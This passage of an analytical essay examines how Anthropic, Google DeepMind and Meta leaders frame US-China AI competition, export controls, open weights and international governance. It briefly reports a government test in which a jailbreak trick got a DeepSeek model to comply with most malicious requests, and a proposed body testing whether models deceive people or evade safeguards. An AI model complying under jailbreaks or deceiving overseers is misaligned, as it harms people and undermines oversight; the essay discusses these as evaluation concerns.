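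His own estimate of progress supports the same conclusion. If methods improve fourfold each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips can match the leader's present model after two years, because 4 × 4 = 16. It gets there sooner if it also acquires more chips, and later if the leader keeps the new methods secret. By this estimate, a severe chip shortage delays a rival but doesn't exclude it. Amodei accepted this in February, when he told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible" and that the world would eventually need some form of international governance. He hoped that America would negotiate it from a position of strength, which is a more plausible but much smaller aim than an eternal 1991.

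### Tegmark's objection

Soon after Amodei published the entente strategy, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, attacked it in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that the strategy was against America's own interests, whatever one thinks of China.

Tegmark wrote that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thought people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finished first would have built something that nobody controlled. If America and China fought it out, he wrote, "the only winners will be machines". An ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but both sides would lose this "suicide race" if either finished it.

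Tegmark proposed instead to develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and no company could deploy AGI until it had shown with numbers that the system was safe. He expected the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow.

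The objection is powerful because it doesn't depend on trusting China. Even someone who fears a worldwide dictatorship more than human extinction gains nothing from building a machine that nobody can control. But the objection depends heavily on the claim that AGI will come before the means to control it. If researchers solve the control problem first, someone can win the race, and it matters a great deal who does. The alternative is also incomplete, because a government will hold back its own AGI out of self-interest only if it believes that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that is more confident, or more reckless, will carry on.

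### Amodei's answers

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was still worried about a race. He thought the worst case was for the two countries to be neck and neck, because neither could then risk slowing down. He said that people who opposed American AI legislation on the grounds that China would jump ahead were "absolutely correct". A lead would remove that difficulty, he argued, because if America were "two years ahead", it could spend perhaps six months of that time making its systems safe.

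A country can get such a lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, but speeding up takes away time it needs for caution. Export controls appealed to Amodei mainly because they slow the rival instead. He added that the plan might prove futile.

Amodei was sceptical about agreements with China. He said that a law can bind every American AI company, but that between the two countries there is something like "Hobbesian international anarchy". He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and that governments should pursue them for that gain. He thought only compelling evidence that AI threatened every country would change the situation, and he told those who want a pause that their first task was to produce it.

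This partly answers Tegmark's claim that racing means cutting corners. But a lead over China doesn't make any American company stop for six months, since each still has to fear the others. Only a law requiring a pause could do that, and export controls don't include one. Amodei also didn't say why six months would be enough, while Tegmark was prepared to wait another couple of decades. The two disagree mainly about how hard it is to control AI smarter than people. Amodei's plan makes sense if that takes months to work out, but a two-year lead is of little use if it takes decades.

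### The bar on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic's terms of service already ruled out customers in China, but Chinese companies could get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which Anthropic published on 4 September 2025, barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever that organisation operates.

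Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer. It also feared that these companies would use Claude for military purposes or for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. OpenAI had begun to block developers in China in July 2024, though Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes Anthropic's restriction as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), Anthropic was the first major American AI company to publicly exclude customers because of who owned them, and the change could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

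The ban fits poorly with what Amodei told ChinaTalk seven months earlier. He said American companies could rent out their models to people in China for work on cancer drugs or cleaner energy while blocking military uses, and that this "should happen". He was describing a future arrangement, since Anthropic did not serve China at the time. But the new rule excludes customers based on ownership, not use, so a Chinese-owned drug company in Singapore can't use Claude even to look for a cancer drug. The entente strategy needs both a threat and an offer, and the rule makes the offer smaller.

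### The papers of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as a turbulent rite of passage for humanity. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That demand addressed a gap in the entente strategy, which aimed to give democracies great military power but included little about how they should limit themselves.

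Anthropic returned to China on 14 May with Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that it published while Trump was visiting Beijing. It sets out two versions of the year 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them widely in its economy and its army and sells them cheaply abroad. Anthropic made three requests:

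- The government should stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment.
- It should deter distillation and help American companies to detect it.
- It should promote exports of American AI.

The company supported these requests mainly with figures on computing power. It cited one estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another that stricter controls would leave America with about eleven times as much as China's AI sector. By the arithmetic above, an elevenfold shortage corresponds to at most about 21 months, which falls within Anthropic's own range. Anthropic also argued that Chinese laboratories take less care over safety. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. In an American government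 test that used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

In the same paper, Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and preferred to speak of a continuing contest for advantage. Yet it also wrote of "a race for compute" and of democracies "winning in 2028", so the paper still counts as race rhetoric by the five markers. Anthropic also supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, which it thought would go best while America had a large lead. None of its three requests would have placed a safety duty on American companies.

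Amodei raised that duty again in July. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the US government was considering restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter opposing them, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He wanted to end sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

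He added that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-made biological weapons. His answers in February 2025 were less hopeful.

Amodei wrote in the post that his "primary concern" was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He ranked misuse by criminals and AI that escapes control second. He wrote that he had held these positions for many years, but in 2023 he had wanted senators to focus first on biological misuse. He probably held both fears all along but changed the order in which he presented them to the public.

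### The charge of self-interest

Critics think Anthropic has found a patriotic reason to handicap its competitors. Chip controls don't hurt Anthropic, but they hold back its Chinese rivals. Action against distillation would protect its models from imitators, and export promotion would help it find customers abroad. Compulsory tests may also suit a large company with many safety researchers better than a smaller rival. Tegmark hinted at this criticism in 2024, when he said that industries from tobacco to oil have invented creative arguments to protect their profits. The Decoder reports that after the January 2026 essay, critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnerships with Palantir.

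Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made a more detailed case in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He accused Anthropic of using a permanent emergency for its own purposes. The decisive years were 2026 and 2027 in January 2025 but had moved to 2028 by May 2026, so that transformative AI is "always two years away from being two years away". He also thought policymakers were trusting Anthropic's technical authority too readily. Many of the people best able to criticise the paper, he wrote, now work for Anthropic or hope to. He doubted that Anthropic, which had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books, was the right company to complain about distillation.

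Ding disputed the substance as well. He had studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that economies and armies took decades to absorb them. If AI spreads as slowly, he argued, a two-year lead is worth little, and it matters more that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. He rejected the idea that China would win if its models merely matched America's, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. He wasn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and pointed out that tighter chip controls make cooperation with China harder.

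Nationalists in both countries have also criticized Anthropic. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the May paper ill-timed and complained that it did not advocate dialogue, although Anthropic had supported talks on safety. In the US, RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) argued that restricting chip exports had lost America foreign markets and encouraged its rivals to build their own infrastructure. It also quoted a former Trump official who called Anthropic "a safe haven for Biden officials".

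Ding's complaint about dates is weaker than it looks, because Amodei's prediction that very powerful AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 is compatible with Anthropic's later statement that it expected such systems to have arrived by 2028. Some abilities also spread faster than electricity did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But reorganising an army is harder than fixing a web browser, and Ding's evidence about adoption weakens the bipolar argument, because Amodei had offered little more than a guess that China would be better at military uses.

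Chip controls help Anthropic, but self-interest doesn't explain everything Amodei and the company have done. In 2023 he proposed tests that might have slowed down his own company. In 2025 Anthropic gave up Chinese-owned customers, although this also kept its models away from possible imitators. In July 2026 Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, even though, as he pointed out, a ban would have protected companies like his from competition.

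### The dispute with the Pentagon

The entente strategy requires close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, but in 2026 Anthropic was fighting its own government in court. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI* (2026) says the company published its May paper during what might be an "existential legal battle".

The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to military systems.

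A federal court in California found in a preliminary ruling that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but a federal appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case went on.

Anthropic put its military business at risk to keep its two conditions, so a search for contracts does not easily explain the dispute. The conditions match the demand in Amodei's January essay that democracies not come to resemble their adversaries. But the government's supporters can point out that Anthropic wrote in the May paper that responsibility for AI's rules should rest with "democratically elected governments", yet refused the terms of one in this dispute. Anthropic can reply that any supplier may refuse to sell its product for a particular use, and that a democracy differs from an autocracy partly because companies can refuse. Amodei's 2024 strategy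 did not say who should set the limits when a democratic government and the company that builds its AI disagree.

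## Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis's case for international cooperation

Demis Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory from London. He co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, in 2010, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2024, while Altman and Amodei wrote about a contest with autocracies, Hassabis told interviewers that AI needed international agreement and that the last steps to AGI should be a shared scientific project. He later moved closer to their position. In February 2025 he signed a Google post saying that democracies should lead in AI, and in July 2026 he asked the United States to set up a body to test every country's most powerful models.

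### The interviews of 2024

Hassabis published no long essay on the subject in 2024, so the evidence for his views that year comes mostly from spoken remarks. In February, Dwarkesh Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast who should control superhuman AI. Hassabis said the technology was much bigger than any one company or industry, and that governments, universities and civil society all had to help decide how to use it. He called the British safety summit of November 2023, where China had signed the closing declaration, a big success. He said there would ideally be a discussion "at sort of the UN level if possible".

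Patel also asked Hassabis how he would stop foreign agents from stealing a model's weights, which gave him an opening for race rhetoric. Hassabis agreed that "rogue nation-states" had a strong incentive to try, but he named no country and talked about firewalls, secure data centres and computers cut off from outside networks. Altman raised the same danger in his op-ed five months later and made it part of his case for an American-led coalition.

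At the TED conference that spring, the host asked how rival companies would avoid reckless gambles to catch up with one another. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Hassabis said the competition was probably acceptable for the time being because the technology was still young. He said that as AGI got closer, the laboratories would have to collaborate more, and governments and universities would have to help prevent a "runaway race dynamic" between companies.

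Hassabis did mention China on Google DeepMind's podcast in August, as an example of why rules have to cross borders, since an AI system that China deployed would not stay there. In November, less than two weeks after the presidential election, he and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote an op-ed for Fortune (2024). They wanted regulation that would advance "opportunities that benefit everyone".

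None of these statements is race rhetoric by the five markers. Hassabis named no rival and wanted no country to win. However, the interviewers mostly asked him about companies, and answers in conversation are less deliberate than an essay. The best evidence that he was holding back is therefore the exchange about stolen weights, because he was asked about hostile states and still didn't frame the issue as a contest.

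### A CERN for AI

Hassabis has long wanted something like CERN for the final few years before AGI. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, member states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone, and physicists from all over the world use them. Hassabis never set his idea out as a plan, but the main steps are clear from his interviews.

Under Hassabis's plan, companies would keep competing while their systems were still fairly weak. When AGI came near, they would stop, and the world's best scientists would finish the work together. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would join them to work out what people want from the technology. The group would build the first AGI on a design it could show to be safe, with mathematical guarantees if possible and practical ones if not. Many other systems could then be based on that design, and different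 people and countries could have their own.

The CERN for AI is meant to prevent haste from leading to an unsafe design being built first. Hassabis told TED that there are probably many safe ways to build AGI and some unsafe ones, and that humanity has to get through a "bottleneck" in which the first systems are of the safe kind. Like Tegmark, he fears that racing leads to machines nobody controls, but Tegmark wanted to keep AGI off the market until someone had proved it safe, while Hassabis wants to build it through international cooperation. Unlike the IAEA-style agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023, the project would build AGI itself and not just inspect other people's work.

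Hassabis left China's place in the project vague. "All the best minds in the world" should include Chinese scientists, but he didn't say whether the Chinese government would be a member, help to pay, or receive the finished system. The example of CERN doesn't settle this, since Chinese physicists work on its experiments although China is not a member state.

The comparison also fails on secrecy. Physicists can publish what they learn about particles without arming anyone, but Hassabis thinks a hostile government could turn AGI to harmful ends, and he has said that openness becomes dangerous as systems grow more capable. A joint project would have to either share its results with China, trusting a government that American officials regard as a military rival, or exclude China and give it a strong reason to run its own project, which would revive the race.

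It is also unclear who would decide that the final steps had begun. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI better than humans at everything might be one or two years away, while Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. On those estimates, Amodei would have had to stop competing at once, years before Hassabis.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google revised its 2018 AI principles and dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis and Manyika signed the announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*, which mentions neither weapons nor the pledge.

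They gave three reasons for the revision. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use. The G7 countries and international standards organisations had published common principles, which companies could now follow. The third reason was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex political landscape. They wrote, "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," and wanted companies and governments with democratic values to create AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

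The spread of AI and the new international principles justify updating a document that was nearly seven years old, but not dropping its ban on weapons. Only the argument about competition supports dropping the ban, and only partly, because a company can help democracies defend their computer networks and still refuse to build weapons. Google kept a commitment to international law and human rights and promised to weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, but it makes that judgement itself, case by case, whereas the old pledge ruled out a whole class of work in advance.

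The sentence about democracies is close to the one OpenAI published in October 2024, including the list of values. It falls just short of race rhetoric by the five markers, because the post names no rival and contains no request to the government, and "should lead" is weaker than "must win". But it goes further than anything Hassabis said in his 2024 interviews.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for *Time*, Perrigo (2025) also pressed Hassabis on a commitment he had obtained when Google bought DeepMind, that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. Google was now selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, and Perrigo asked whether Hassabis had compromised to get the chance to build AGI.

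Hassabis said he didn't think so. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win any more. He also pointed out that open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama were nearly as good as the best closed ones, so anyone could already use AI for anything. He said Google would save its specially built work for areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He called this a moral duty and "very important for the West".

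Open models do weaken the old promise, since an army that can download a good model loses little if Google refuses to sell it one. But they also make Google's help less necessary. His examples don't explain the change of principles either, because a pledge against weapons would not have stopped Google from working on cyber defence or biosecurity. When he said that nothing had changed about the company's principles, he was describing only the general test of benefits and risks, not the specific promise, which Google had dropped.

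Hassabis held back from race language in 2024. From February 2025 he shared Altman's and Amodei's belief that democracies ought to lead, and he said so both in his own words and in a corporate post, though he mostly spoke more softly than they did. Unlike Amodei, he didn't ask for tighter chip controls or military superiority, and in the *Time* interview he said that the question of international standards and cooperation kept him awake at night.

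Hassabis's milder language is a poor guide to his company's dealings with militaries. Amodei spoke far more harshly about autocracies, yet Anthropic risked its military business in 2026 to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Google dropped its general pledge on weapons in 2025, and a later responsibility report confirmed that the revised principles still guide its work (Google, 2026).

### Paris, London and Davos

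A week after the post appeared, Hassabis warned at the AI Action Summit in Paris that a race makes AI harder to keep safe. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* quotes him as saying that rules had to be international because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". He had no specific recipe for cooperation and wasn't hopeful, since the world had done so badly on climate change. He repeated the point in London that June, saying that some form of cooperation was essential but looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*, an AFP report in The Star.

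Hassabis didn't say who was to blame for the lack of cooperation. In Paris, 58 countries, including China, had signed a call for closer coordination on AI governance. The United States and Britain, the two governments closest to Google DeepMind, refused to sign, and the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. China's signature proves little, because the text contained no enforceable commitments, but the American and British refusals make it hard to blame China alone.

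At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other major company in the world agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, and described his CERN for AI. He then said, as quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, that a pause by one company, one nation "or even the West" would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

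According to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises interviews, he said in the same interview that the Chinese companies might be only six months behind the frontier, rather than one or two years. He considered ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the most capable. He said DeepSeek had exaggerated how little computing power it needed, since it had built partly on the output of Western models. He added that no Chinese company had yet shown it could "innovate beyond the frontier".

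Amodei said in 2025 that America could spend six months of a two-year lead on making its systems safe. If the lead is only six months, a pause of that length would use up all of it. For Hassabis, that means no country can risk slowing down alone, so the pause has to be international, while Amodei's view is that America must first widen its lead.

Hassabis and Amodei discussed this in Davos, in a session the World Economic Forum published as a podcast. Hassabis named competition between the United States and China as an obstacle and asked for minimum safety standards across borders. He thought a slightly slower pace would be good. Amodei said he would like that too, but that America could not slow down while its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed. If America stopped selling chips to those adversaries, he said, the only competition left would be "between me and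 Demis", and the two of them could work that out. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said that a CERN for AI was "a million years" from the real world.

Amodei's approach has the advantage of not needing China's consent. But it works only if the chip controls are effective, and China may be less willing to sign an agreement later if America has deliberately held it back. Hassabis's approach needs China's consent from the start, and he had no proposal for getting it.

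His estimate of the gap soon looked cautious, since Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models in July. Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that many people suspected its developer, Moonshot, of distilling it from those models. If they were right, Hassabis's caveat still applied, because distillation helps a developer catch up but not get ahead.

### Mallaby's biography

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, published *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, in 2026. The book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council's *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. According to a review in The Wire, Mallaby documents a series of failed attempts to govern AI, including OpenAI's non-profit board, the Bletchley Park summit and Hassabis's own hope for a body like CERN.

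Hassabis appeared with Mallaby in London that April. In *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, Ahmed (2026) reports him saying that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" mattered more than the commercial race, but that his company was "only one actor" alongside five or six other leaders and China. Asked whether the world could trust Hassabis, Mallaby said he was very confident that Hassabis's values were good. Mallaby knows him far better than most critics do, but he is not a detached judge because, as his biographer, he depends on Hassabis's time.

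Good values would not settle the matter, because Hassabis also likes to win. When OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google had a competing product, he responded, "This is war". A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong finds a tension in Mallaby's portrait between a scientist who wants knowledge for its own sake and a man who wants to play the pivotal role. Someone who wants that role may find it hard to hand the last steps to a committee of nations.

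### An American standards body

By the summer of 2026 Hassabis was no longer waiting for every country to agree. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France on 17 June, he and Amodei called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to two unnamed people interviewed by CNBC and cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* attributes the most hostile part of the pitch, a trade arrangement for chips that would exclude China, to Amodei. On the same day, Quartz (2026) reports, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, which was closer in form to what Hassabis had wanted in 2024.

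Four weeks later Hassabis published the long essay that he had not written in 2024. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The new body would work in stages:

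1. It would set benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open.
2. Developers would voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards.
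3. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Hassabis wrote that the industry was "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He presented this as a problem because AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it. He didn't name China or say that anyone should win. He hoped that the American body would be a starting point for shared international standards, and that everyone would have access to AI's benefits.

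The proposal thus starts with national rules but aims at international cooperation. In *AI*, a commentary on leadership, Kellerman infers that Hassabis knew how hard global cooperation would be and thought it better to start in one country than not at all. National rules have spread before. Kahn points out that many countries rely on the American drug regulator's decisions when judging which medicines are safe. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass the proposed tests, and the Chinese government might then find it convenient to accept the same ones.

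But the body would have little power over anyone who could do without the American market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that access to this market is the only incentive Hassabis offers foreign companies. Kahn adds that a government could build a dangerous model only for its own army and never submit it. A Chinese laboratory could also publish a model with open weights at home and Americans could download it, so the body would have to police users. And if the laboratories it supervises slowed down, the others could carry on, which is the problem Amodei had raised in Davos.

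Critics also doubted whether such a body would be strict at home. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory. FINRA itself is not an encouraging model. A consultancy found that FINRA labeled no high-risk brokers "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although at least 13 firms seemed to deserve it. Large AI companies would pay for the new body much as brokers pay for FINRA. Hassabis partly answered these concerns in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), saying that independent experts should hold a majority on the board.

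### Is internationalism cheap?

Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, prefers Hassabis to Amodei and Altman, but points out that supporting a pause if everyone joins is "a pretty easy thing to say". Nobody expected everyone to join, so Hassabis could please safety advocates and keep building. The CERN idea is also easy to support, because a chief executive cannot create an international laboratory and will not lose money by calling for one. Meanwhile, Google competed as hard as anyone. In the same TED interview where he asked for more collaboration, Hassabis said that Google would invest more than $100 billion in computing over time.

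Hassabis argues that restraint by one company achieves nothing, because the others carry on and the risk stays the same. This is a reasonable defence against the demand that Google stop on its own, but it doesn't cover everything he might have done alone. Google could have kept its pledge on weapons whatever other companies did, and he defended dropping it. OpenAI showed in September 2026 that a company can pause work on its most capable models by itself, at least for a while.

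Wright himself answers the objection by saying that Hassabis has wanted international institutions for many years, so he isn't just telling one audience what it wants to hear. That is some evidence that he means it, although a person can sincerely want something without giving anything up for it.

The Standards Body is better evidence, because Washington could actually set it up. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, and he wanted the body to be operating before the end of 2026. Within a week, according to Kahn, Altman and Elon Musk had both called the plan thoughtful, and Bloomberg was reporting that the administration was considering such a body. If it were created, Google would have to show its models to outsiders before release, and might one day have to slow down. But the first stage is voluntary, and Google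 can begin it without anyone's permission. In the essay, Hassabis did not promise that his laboratory would hand over its next model 30 days early if its competitors refused to do the same.

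## Meta: open weights presented as an American advantage

Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei both want democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, but they favored nearly opposite policies. In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that American companies should publish their models, because keeping them closed would hurt America and its allies and would not stop China from getting the models. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies, days after a report that researchers with ties to China's military had adapted one of them. Since then Chinese labs have taken the lead in open-weight models, and Meta has begun to keep some of its models closed.

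### From courting Beijing to warning about it

China has blocked Facebook since 2009, and Zuckerberg spent years trying without success to bring it back. In 2014 he answered questions in Mandarin at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and in 2016 he posted a photograph of himself jogging through the smog in Tiananmen Square. Later that year the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had built software that could keep posts from appearing in particular places, to help the company enter China.

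In April 2018 Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which kinds of legislation would help and which would not. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Zuckerberg said that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American companies still had to be able to innovate with such features "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors". An Associated Press photographer photographed his notes, which included a similar answer in case anyone asked about breaking up Facebook. He thought a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

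The remark was one sentence in hours of testimony, and it was about companies rather than political systems. Zuckerberg went further in an October 2019 speech at Georgetown University, where he contrasted American free expression with Chinese censorship. He admitted that he had worked hard to bring Facebook to China but had never reached an agreement with Beijing. By then, criticizing China could no longer hurt his chances of operating there, though he had also learned firsthand what its government demands of a social network.

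### The letter of July 2024

On 23 July 2024, two days before Altman's op-ed, Meta released Llama 3.1, and Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Most of the letter had nothing to do with China. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its commercial rivals. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and said he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike companies with closed models, did not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them cost it little.

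He then turned to people who wanted to close American models to keep them from China. His answer had four steps:

1. Closing the models won't work. China is good at espionage, most technology companies have weak security, and "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy".
2. So if every leading model were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have them, while startups, universities and small businesses would miss out.
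3. America's advantage is decentralised, open innovation, so closing its models also makes it less likely to lead at all.
4. America should therefore build an open ecosystem, and its leading companies should work closely with the government and its allies to keep a lasting first-mover advantage.

The reference to a thumb drive was hardly an exaggeration, since the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. But a thief would still have to reach the file, and a company can make that much harder.

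The argument depends mostly on its first step. If China gets the models either way, closing them has drawbacks and no benefit, and even a small gain from openness is enough to justify it. If companies can keep the models from China, the case for openness depends almost entirely on the third step, and the government has to weigh what allies gain against what China gains.

Several years of failed attempts by Chinese spies to steal the leading models would be good evidence against the first step. Outsiders may never hear of a successful theft, so they have to rely on an indirect test. If Chinese laboratories regularly received stolen weights, their models should match the best American ones within weeks. This test would miss a stolen model used only by an army or spy agency.

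Zuckerberg's argument also depended on theft being nearly as bad as publication. A spy agency that steals a model may get it months late and has a reason to hide it, whereas every Chinese business, university and police force can have a published model the day it is released. Sexton, in *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, made the more careful claim that closed models are practically impossible to protect from China "indefinitely". But a company only needs to protect a model until it is out of date, which may take less than a year.

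The second step overstates what allies would lose, since startups and universities can pay to use closed models. They would still lose the ability to run a model on their own computers, change it freely and keep using it if the supplier raises prices or withdraws it.

The letter is a borderline case of race rhetoric. Zuckerberg named China and wanted America to stay ahead, but he discussed the subject in only one passage and used none of Altman's language about a choice between two worlds.

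### Llama for the American military

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was Meta's president of global affairs in 2024. On 4 November, the day before the presidential election, he announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to American agencies working on defence and national security, and their contractors. He named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

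Meta's own terms prohibited military use, so this was an exception for one side. Clegg justified it mainly by predicting that the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and with Android, Google's operating system for phones. He said this would happen "whether the United States engages or not", and that the standard would then underlie technology, manufacturing and finance everywhere. China was investing heavily in open models, and he wanted American ones to "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere", which he argued was in the interest of the whole democratic world.

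Clegg's post is clearer race rhetoric than Zuckerberg's letter, because he named the rival, said who should win and set democracies against China. He asked for no new law, but Meta had reason to fear the ENFORCE Act, a bill before Congress that would let the government control exports of AI models. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, read the post as an attempt to make Meta's kind of openness the accepted one. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, did not think Llama qualified, because Meta withheld its training data and restricted its use.

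### ChatBIT

Three days before Clegg's post, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers were using Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which were part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had further trained a 2023 Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They named the new model ChatBIT and meant it for gathering and processing intelligence. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

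The paper is strong evidence that Meta could not enforce its terms, but it does little to show that Llama made China's army more dangerous. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do or whether anyone had put it into service. News reports said that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) explains that the comparison was with Vicuna-13B, another small Llama-based model, whose developers had made the 90% claim. The tests included BLEU and ROUGE, which score how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described an American army laboratory and Vicuna did not.

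Cheung also found that engineers at a state aircraft manufacturer had used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, which raised the score of their jamming strategies in a simulation by about 25 to 31 percent. Cheung found, too, that police researchers in eastern China were studying Llama for summarising incidents and deciding where to send officers, and called Meta's licence terms "paper tigers".

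Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments that developers train such models on. In a further statement, quoted by Meyer, Meta called the role of one outdated American model "irrelevant". The company said China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States, and Chinese companies were releasing open models "as fast—or faster".

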